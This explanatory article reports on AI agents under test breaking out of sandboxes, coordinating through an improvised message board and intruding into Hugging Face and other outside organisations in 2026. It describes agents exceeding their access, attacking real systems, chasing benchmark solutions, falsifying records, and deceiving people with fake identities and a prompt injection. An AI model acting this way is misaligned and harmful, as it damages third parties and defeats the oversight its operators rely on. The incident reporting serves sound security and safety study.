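# Autonomous AI agents that break into online platforms, and the case for defending with AI

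## What is an autonomous intrusion, and why are online platforms exposed to it?

An autonomous intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer system in which AI agents choose and carry out nearly all the steps. In a prominent case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) briefly describes the incident. Criminals and governments also use agents for parts of their intrusions, but in those cases a person still wants the break-in to happen.

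### Models, agents and the software around them

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or visit a website. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Ordinary software, called a harness or scaffold, connects the model to the tools. It lists the available tools in the model's input, finds any tool request in the model's output, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's next input.

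The agent therefore works in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks it to find out why a website has stopped loading. The model produces a command that lists recent errors, and the harness runs the command and returns the list. The list shows that the database rejected the site's password, so the model produces a command that opens the settings file. The loop continues until the site loads or time runs out. A failed step is only a small setback, because the model can use the error message to choose the next step.

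These loops can be long. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), agents attacking known software flaws called the model an average of 375 times per task with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 289 times with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The harness and the environment it runs in also determine what an agent can reach. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment that gave agents a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software packages, with separate network controls. Some harnesses let one agent start several others and exchange messages with them.

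### The stages of an intrusion

Larkfield Albums, an invented company, has a website that turns customers' photographs into printed books. An intruder starts with reconnaissance, reading the public pages, working out what software the site runs on, and noticing that anyone may upload a picture. The intruder then gains first access through the upload page. The program that shrinks each picture has a flaw, and a specially built picture makes it run the intruder's instructions.

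At this point the intruder controls one program with few rights. A badly configured maintenance tool then lets the intruder act as the machine's administrator. This is privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a system than its owner granted. An administrator can read everything on the machine, including the credential (a password, token or key that proves to a system who is asking) that the picture program uses to reach the company's storage. The intruder uses it to log in to the storage server and from there to the customer database. This is lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation. Finally, the intruder copies the customers' names, addresses and photographs to a machine elsewhere.

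Real intrusions skip some stages and repeat others. Someone who finds an employee's password in a public file doesn't need a software flaw to get in. To describe intrusions in more detail, security staff use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 broad aims, called tactics.

An attacker must also find a way to use a flaw. The one in Larkfield's picture program might only crash it, and turning that crash into control of the machine can take an expert a lot of work. The result of that work is called an exploit. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers a model that can exploit flaws much more dangerous than one that can only find them. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker uses before those who could fix it know about it. Its victims are in the worst position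 because they have no fix to install.

### Who picks the target and who takes the steps

*A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, arranges malicious uses of AI by how autonomous the AI is. At one end, a model produces a script or a phishing message and a person takes over. At the other, a person sets a goal and an agent carries out the steps. In all of these uses, someone wanted the attack. Nobody wanted the July intrusion, so the scale needs another level to include it.

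In the least autonomous cases, a person uses AI for single tasks. Larkfield's intruder might ask a chatbot for help with the rigged picture and do the rest by hand. Much of the known criminal use looks like this. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over the year to March 2026. Of the account holders, 69% had used Anthropic's models to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% had used them for lateral movement. These percentages are a poor guide to attackers in general, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to classify and covered only activity on Anthropic's own models.

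In a more autonomous intrusion, a person chooses Larkfield as the target and decides what to take, and an agent carries out the stages of the attack. The standard example is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic named and disclosed in November 2025. Guru and colleagues describe it as human intent with AI execution. The agent mapped networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected credentials and moved laterally, while the operators set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

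An undirected intrusion is one that agents carry out as a means to some other task, without any person asking for it. For example, a designer might ask an agent to finish a brochure with a certain photograph, and the agent, unable to find the picture in public, might break into Larkfield to get it. OpenAI's agents come close to this. They were told to hack, but only practice targets inside a test. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The International AI Safety Report 2026 had distinguished between helping with the steps of an attack and carrying out a whole one. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the report's experts knew of no attack that was autonomous from start to finish, a finding that the July incident has since made out of date.

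An intrusion can be both directed and autonomous when a person chooses the target and the aim and an AI agent carries out the steps.

Under the law, whether a person chose the target matters more than how much of the hacking they did. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that the offence is hacking a website "knowingly", and added that the law on AI-enabled hacking remains unclear. A spy who directs an agent to break into a ministry's systems does so knowingly, even if the agent does nearly all the work. When nobody directed the intrusion, perhaps nobody knew about it, and the question is then whether the people who ran the agent took enough care.

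Deterrence has the same problem. Arrest, sanctions and retaliation can deter criminal gangs and governments because the people in them weigh the consequences before they act. When no person decides to attack, the threat of punishment can only work earlier, by influencing how securely a company confines its agents.

Defenders face a different problem at each degree of autonomy. When a model has only written the malware, Sophos expects existing detection to keep working, because defenders still receive files they can inspect, though perhaps many more of them. Malware that asks a language model for new commands while it runs, as LameHug did against Ukrainian government targets in 2025, leaves less in the file for a scanner to recognise. An agent that runs the operation itself shortens the time between reconnaissance and attack. With an undirected intrusion, defenders also can't use motive to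 predict the target. A site that happens to store the answers to a test, unlike a bank, has little reason to expect an attack.

The number of techniques an attacker uses does not show how much an agent is doing either. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, and Guru and colleagues found several low-risk actors who used more. The campaign stood out for how its scaffold chained ordinary techniques together, which the catalogue had no entry for.

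### Why hosted platforms are exposed

A hosted platform is an online service that stores or runs its users' code, data or models on its own machines. It routinely accepts files from strangers, and to preview a dataset it has to open it. Some dataset formats point to other files, some contain templates for the software to fill in, and some come with a small program that loads the data. Each of these gives the uploader some influence over what the platform's machines do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies this data processing as where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", and the July intrusion into the company's systems began there.

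Platforms are vulnerable partly because of features built for convenience. According to Willison, Hugging Face's software library for datasets used to run code that came with a dataset. Its developers gradually restricted this, and a July 2025 release removed the setting that allowed it. Other services run strangers' code as their main product. An intruder can start a program on these services without exploiting a flaw, so the platform relies on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems.

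Platforms also issue many credentials. A user who wants to upload files automatically needs a token, and many tokens allow changes as well as reading. People paste tokens into scripts, publish the scripts, and forget the tokens are there. A token works for anyone who finds it until someone cancels it, and a login with it looks much like the real user's activity. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in one public dataset on the platform.

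Platforms are also exposed through their connections to other systems. The machine that previews a dataset needs access to the storage, which an outside cloud company may host. Engineers reach both through a private network, and they keep their code and internal messages on other services. Each connection needs its own credential, so an intruder who takes over one machine can find the credentials to enter the next. OpenAI warns that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that a security team may miss when it assesses each weakness separately. Other organisations also download models and software from these platforms and run them, so an intruder who altered a popular file could reach many machines. Hugging Face checked for this after the intrusion and found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

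### How laboratories test hacking ability

AI companies use refusal training and filters to stop their commercial models from helping with attacks. They switch some of these safeguards off when they measure a model's hacking ability, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it, and they want to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed. OpenAI runs such tests without its production filters for this reason, and uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

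The filters make a large difference to the score. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and the remaining attempts never got past reconnaissance. Refusal training still had some effect with the filters off, as GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. A test of this kind gives a capable model a hacking task with reduced safeguards, so the safety of outsiders depends mostly on the sandbox.

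Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag tasks, a format familiar from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attack can reach it, and contestants submit it to prove they succeeded. The flaws they exploit are usually artificial and in fairly small programs. ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, also uses flags, but its flaws are real and have all since been repaired. Of its 898 tasks, 520 concern ordinary programs and software libraries, 185 the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 the core of the Linux operating system.

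If Larkfield's picture program were an ExploitGym task, the agent would receive the program's source code, a description of its flaw and a picture that triggers the flaw. The agent would then have to produce a picture that takes control of the program, and use that control to fetch the flag from a practice machine. Wang and colleagues allowed two hours per task and blocked nearly all internet access except software downloads, partly to stop agents from looking up answers.

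An agent earns the point only if it obtains the flag by exploiting the flaw given in the task. Because a program may contain an easier flaw, a separate AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges which one the exploit used. The prompt also includes this requirement. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post, quotes it as saying that the exploit "must rely on the given vulnerability". Two of the researchers checked the judging by labelling 58 attempts by hand. One AI judge agreed with them on all 58 and another on 56.

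In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while no other model solved more than 54. The researchers ran these tests without standard protections, such as randomizing where a program keeps its data in memory. When they turned the protections on and repeated the successful tasks, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked. The two models also captured 69 and 90 more flags, respectively, that did not count because the agents had used a different flaw from the one they were given. Usually an agent had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it had decided that the given flaw would not work and searched for a new one.

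Sometimes that conclusion may have been right. Some real flaws can only crash a program, and the benchmark lacks reference solutions for some tasks, so it doesn't show which flaws these are. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that the benchmark's designers think 60 to 70% of the tasks are solvable with the protections off. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its own tests, some of which used far more computation than its public products allow. The other 78% have at least one correct answer, so either the designers' estimate was too low or some of those answers used methods that their judges would have rejected.

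## How did OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face?

The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through Artifactory, a software package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy so that the agents could install software without their own internet connection. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory could fetch it from the internet. But the store could also reach places that were off limits to the agents, and agents in separate sandboxes shared it, so one could come across what another had left there.

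### A package store becomes a message board

The misuse began during training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request the attacker could not send directly. The attempt failed, but it left a file in the store.

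On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and began to add their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them write to the store, so they did not have to exploit a flaw.

By 26 May the forged requests worked, partly because of information in the notes, and agents reached the internet through Artifactory. On the same day, agents that could browse through a separate, filtered service found six Hugging Face users' publicly exposed credentials. The agents used these credentials to create a repository on the platform and a small program there that relayed web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion, though both involved leaked Hugging Face credentials. Around this time an OpenAI team noticed the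 message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

A month later the agents took over the store. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials. The store accepted a forged credential and returned a valid one with administrator rights. Over the next eight days the agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the store's server.

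OpenAI's monitoring detected some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

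Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and the add-ons, and concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The rebuilt store had no shared credential for new research tasks and blocked the functions that the agents had abused. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

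The rebuild fixed the known flaws, but the agents still had a package store to attack. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet see why the message board mattered. It also accepts, with hindsight, that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, because the responders already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and reaching other machines.

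### Out of the sandbox

The rebuilt store contained the agents for just under two days. Agents found another zero-day in Artifactory and, at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, used it to load a page from the bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. On 9 July two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. The second tried to reach the internet directly, ran into OpenAI's network controls, and got around them through Artifactory.

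Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September 2026 investigation of the public traces, concludes that the agents could at first load web pages but not submit anything to them. They worked around this by combining ordinary web services, such as a link shortener and a website screenshot service, to run code and send requests that they could not send themselves.

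The agents also gained access to a computer outside OpenAI with an ordinary internet connection. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running a public application for CyberGym, a set of hacking tests related to ExploitGym. The application did not require users to log in. On 9 July an agent exploited it and gained administrator rights inside the customer's container, the closed-off part of a machine in which the application ran. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

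Hugging Face published its own detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary in which the company calls this machine the "external launchpad" for the whole campaign.

Agents also got into a user's account at another outside company, which stores software files for its users and which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. They found the login details in a public archive of pasted text. From 9 to 13 July they used the account to store attack tools, stolen credentials and data from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of the account.

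On 10 July an agent found the 14 users' leaked Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked that they allowed changes to the platform, and posted them to the message board. Any agent that read the board could then upload files to Hugging Face as if it were one of those users.

### From an uploaded dataset to the internal network

The agents entered Hugging Face's own systems on Saturday 11 July by using two weaknesses in the software that opens uploaded datasets to show a preview.

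The first let them read files. An agent built a dataset that pointed to files on the Hugging Face machine itself. The platform checked which web addresses a dataset could load from but did not check local files, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the IT company noze. At 04:38 UTC the preview returned the machine's internal settings. The agent could not run commands this way, but the settings contained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. Less than half an hour later, the credentials were on the message board.

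The second weakness let the agents run code by making Hugging Face's software treat text in a dataset's template as a program. Agents first ran a command this way at 16:07. They then installed a small program that kept collecting new instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploading the results, which let them control many machines without repeating the attack for every command. They eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets.

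A worker had few rights of its own, so the next step was to gain more, which is called privilege escalation. Hugging Face runs its services on clusters, groups of machines that the program Kubernetes manages together. From a worker, an agent could obtain credentials belonging to the underlying machine and to other services in the cluster. That evening an agent used this access to become administrator of at least one whole machine.

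The agents then gained much wider access because of an old mistake in the setup of a shared tool that Hugging Face staff used to reach their clusters. The tool's account had full administrator rights, and an agent on a worker was able to read its credential. Around midnight, the agent used the credential to list about 54 connected systems and to take an inventory of one cluster with rights equivalent to an administrator's. Early on 12 July, other agents started their own programs in connected clusters, and one of these programs had full access to the machine it ran on. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one worker to this level of control in under 13 hours.

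To move between Hugging Face's systems, the agents mostly used valid credentials. They had collected keys to the company's cloud accounts, code repositories, internal messaging and virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff computers connect as if they were on site. Late on 12 July they enrolled the Modal machine in the VPN, and noze reports that they could reach 181 devices from it. They also had a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to authenticate users, so they could forge valid credentials. An agent used a forged credential to download a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file from a user's account. Swarm traces found that agents also searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their test.

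Early on 13 July the agents downloaded four private code repositories over the VPN. One agent also changed a private repository and opened a draft proposal to merge the change. This made Hugging Face's automated build system run the agent's code, which contacted an outside address. The change never became part of the product. Hugging Face's security team detected the attack partly with AI and cut off network access. The last agent action that Hugging Face recovered came after the cutoff, at 14:14 UTC.

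According to noze, the defences broke on "identities, not on code". That describes the second half of the intrusion well, but the agents first needed the two dataset flaws to reach a worker's settings and run commands on it. Badly stored keys and one account with excessive rights then took them further than any new software flaw, and a human intruder could have used the same mistakes.

### Hundreds of agents and a few coordinators

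METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' behaviour. A researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with them under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym over those days, so most never used the board.

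None of the 1,200 agents should have been able to contact the others. An agent with an impossible task started the message board on the evening of 8 July by creating folders in Artifactory and writing its messages in their names. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and exchanged over a thousand messages. Agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks, and the one that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841. Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed teams.

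About ten hours after the founding, an agent with the same task as the founder joined and became the main organiser. METR calls it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

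Most of this early work had nothing to do with Hugging Face. The agents were looking for ways to pass tasks they could not solve, and they divided the search into several projects. In one project, PHASEONE[big], some long-running agents recruited others that had little of their allowance left. The recruits were persuaded to try experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might produce useful information for the rest. The agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work, but this did not always succeed, and some of the cooperation turned into conflict.

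The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. Agent 38148c, which had posted the 14 leaked credentials, also discovered the file-reading method on 11 July. Another agent reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then dropped other work to try it. In the afternoon an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers and soon coordinated much of what followed. METR estimates that the attack then accounted for about 60% of the messages and files on the board. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. Over 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

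Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. By that morning, all the central coordinators METR had identified were gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The coordinators had helped the attack grow quickly, but it could continue without them. The remaining agents enrolled the Modal machine in the VPN and copied the source code about a day later, using credentials that the larger group had collected on 11 July.

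### The two models

OpenAI describes the model behind most of the attack as a highly capable research model for internal use only. It was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and its training had emphasised persistence and working with other agents. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents running the internal model carried out the main chain of break-ins, from reading the first files on a worker to reaching the cloud accounts and source code. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One repeated the code-running attack on a different worker, but Hugging Face's systems refused its attempts to see more of the cluster. Another took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and read ten rows of a protected dataset. So at least one agent running a model sold to the public,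 with its safeguards reduced, could carry out the decisive attack on Hugging Face after another agent had shown that it worked.

### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, reporting unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. It was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and by 27 July it had found that some was. The summary that Schneier quotes lists five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest they held ExploitGym or CyberGym tasks and solutions. The only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on the dataset server.

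Hugging Face says the break-in did not affect other customers' models, datasets, applications or packages. Its investigators found that its published software matched the expected digital fingerprints, noze reports. They also used network records to rule out bulk copying of the dataset server's database.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "no unauthorized package shipped" does not mean that nobody had the access to change one, and the agents did have that access. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes to its code, whereas OpenAI describes the altered private repository and the draft proposal. Both accounts can be true if the review covered only what remained in the code, since someone closed the proposal and deleted the altered copy.

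Outsiders could also read some of the stolen material. Agents put private data into public Hugging Face datasets, sometimes encrypted, so that other agents could fetch it. The Swarm traces investigators found a long series of shortened web links that the agents had used to store their programs. Some of the links contained Hugging Face access keys and were still public more than two months after the attack. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, but it told the investigators that it had not known about these links.

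### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face knew by 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were. OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about whether its own data was affected. But Willison (2026), summarising OpenAI's conference presentation in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.

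Agents also continued to break into OpenAI's own systems. On 13 July, they had used another zero-day in Artifactory to steal the key it uses to sign administrators' credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found that key among files left in the store and used it to gain administrator access again. Agents then took control of machines in OpenAI's research cloud and read 956 stored secrets. They may also have exposed part of the company's internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

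At 12:03 UTC that day, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by Artifactory accounts. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. Three minutes earlier, an agent had solved one of the benchmark's tasks in the intended way, by exploiting a memory flaw. The responders still had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same Organization 1 account in its evidence. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role the next day.

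The agents had spread far inside OpenAI. In the first hours of 20 July, the responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests had come eleven days after the agents first reached the internet on 8 July. By then, Hugging Face had shut the agents out on its own.

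### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's first disclosure describes a single "autonomous AI agent system" working through a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and its later timeline refers to "the agent". OpenAI and METR describe hundreds of agents with separate tasks. Their description is more reliable on this point because they had the message board and the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records and from logs on the Modal machine, which the agents shared, so their actions could easily look like the work of one attacker.

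The intrusion lasted two and a half days or four and a half, depending on where the count starts. Hugging Face counts "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", from 11 to 13 July, at the start of its timeline, which skybrian reposts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The longer count starts with the first action recovered from the outside machine, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the longer period, 7,677 of which took place on 11 July.

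The companies' timelines also differ on the Modal machine. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows commands running there with administrator rights from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events lists the first code running at 08:30 and confirmed administrator rights at 11:34. The difference does not change the order of the main stages.

It was unclear who owned the application on that machine. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agent had reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym, which it described as the project behind ExploitGym. OpenAI says the CyberGym application belonged to an unnamed Modal customer. That customer could have run CyberGym's tests without belonging to the project that created them, so the Axios report does not establish that CyberGym's researchers were among the victims.

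The accounts also differ on the agents' goal and whether they achieved it. Hugging Face and OpenAI describe an attempt to steal solutions, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", but METR found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to get past the scoring. Both statements can be true if the objective was to obtain the private datasets, because stealing them did not solve the scoring problem.

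### What the outside investigators could check

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the misuse in May and the events of 19 July. Nearly all the transcripts that METR read date from 7 July or later. The review also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another. The history of the missed alerts therefore relies on OpenAI's own account.

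The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. From this sample, they concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

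OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that they knew while drafting that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

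The transcripts were also hard to review because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made errors that took time to notice, and METR could not rule out that they had described the attacking agents' conduct misleadingly. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that the attacking agents had falsified as experiments.

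The total numbers of agents and messages are probably accurate, since they come largely from the board and from the check on the transcripts. METR's descriptions of particular agents and their roles are less certain, because the investigators often could not read enough of a transcript to confirm them. Swarm traces offers a partial check from outside both companies. Its investigators decoded over 80,000 of the agents' programs from the public links, and Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings.

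## Which other AI agents under test have attacked outside systems?

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that agents running their models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI reported further cases. Most of these break-ins happened during tests in environments that one contractor, Irregular, had built. In a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, agents tried to deceive real people.

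### Anthropic's three victims

Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems in six of the 141,006 hacking-test runs in which they could have gained internet access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three victims. The earliest incidents dated from April. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its test records for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day.

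In all six runs, Claude had a capture-the-flag task. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The machines had a live internet connection, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public products, but they still had their safety training.

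The agents got in through simple flaws: weak passwords, services that required no login, a debugging page that displayed credentials, and a web application that let visitors send commands to its database. Anthropic did not find them using any complex flaws.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company in its task had the same name as a real website. In four runs the agent had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs the agent eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. Twice it then concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of the four.

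A document in Claude Mythos 5's practice environment told a made-up company's new developers to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No such package existed, so the agent published a malicious one under that name. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. The malicious code sent the company's credentials back to the agent, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the agent had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then took the date on the machines, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged, and never reconsidered.

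An unreleased research model failed to reach its practice machine, then scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It later noticed that this target belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped without any prompting.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. The models had different tasks and came across different clues, and the model that stopped had already broken in.

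Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected the activity, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its post. The post says at one point that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", which implies all three, but the evidence covers only two. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, also gives the number as two. PyPI's security systems, by contrast, removed the malicious package automatically.

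Anthropic later raised its count to four incidents, all in tests from the same partner. In a wider search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access and found no other case as severe.

### The UK government's test

AISI's agents were told to attack a cyber range, which is a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given them internet access, so they did not need a faulty connection to get online. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that they were meant to use the internet to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

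AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models on two ranges. It found 19 actions, across 10 of those runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people, organisations or services. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long sequence of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found an open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code, then tried to get it accepted. According to a summary from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent emailed both maintainers under invented names. It also posted a prompt injection, text meant to make other people's AI coding assistants run the code.

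The attempt failed because people were suspicious. A member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, which gave the agent brief access to that environment. According to SC Media, Sinan Can Demir, 24, warned the project's maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, edited its earlier posts to look harmless and used a second fake account to vouch for the code, but the maintainer still refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

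The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice it until 28 July, when a general alert flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. No one was watching the agents as they worked. The team ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The agents also had few instructions about the internet. According to OpenAI's account of the incident (2026), the prompt named the networks they could attack and put several systems off limits. But it did not explain how they could use their internet access or forbid deceiving people. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. The conditions explain how the attack was possible, but attacking real targets was still not a reasonable reading of the task, which was to break into a simulated network.

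GPT-5.6 Sol's two incidents were milder. In one, it used a GitHub credential that another company's agent had left in public, tried to get around account and request limits, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it made a server on its test machine reachable from the internet, hosting attack code meant for software inside the range. The setup did not work, and OpenAI knows of no outside system that contacted it.

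The leftover credential resembles the message board at OpenAI, on a smaller scale. AISI reports that one agent posted public offers to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used what it had left, even though the runs were supposed to be independent.

### Irregular's other clients

OpenAI disclosed another break-in on 4 August, the day AISI published its report. Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had attacked a real website during a capture-the-flag test. As in Anthropic's case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, the connection was open by mistake, and the fictional target shared its name with a real site. The model got in through a basic flaw, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't named their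 victims, so both companies' models may have broken into the same site.

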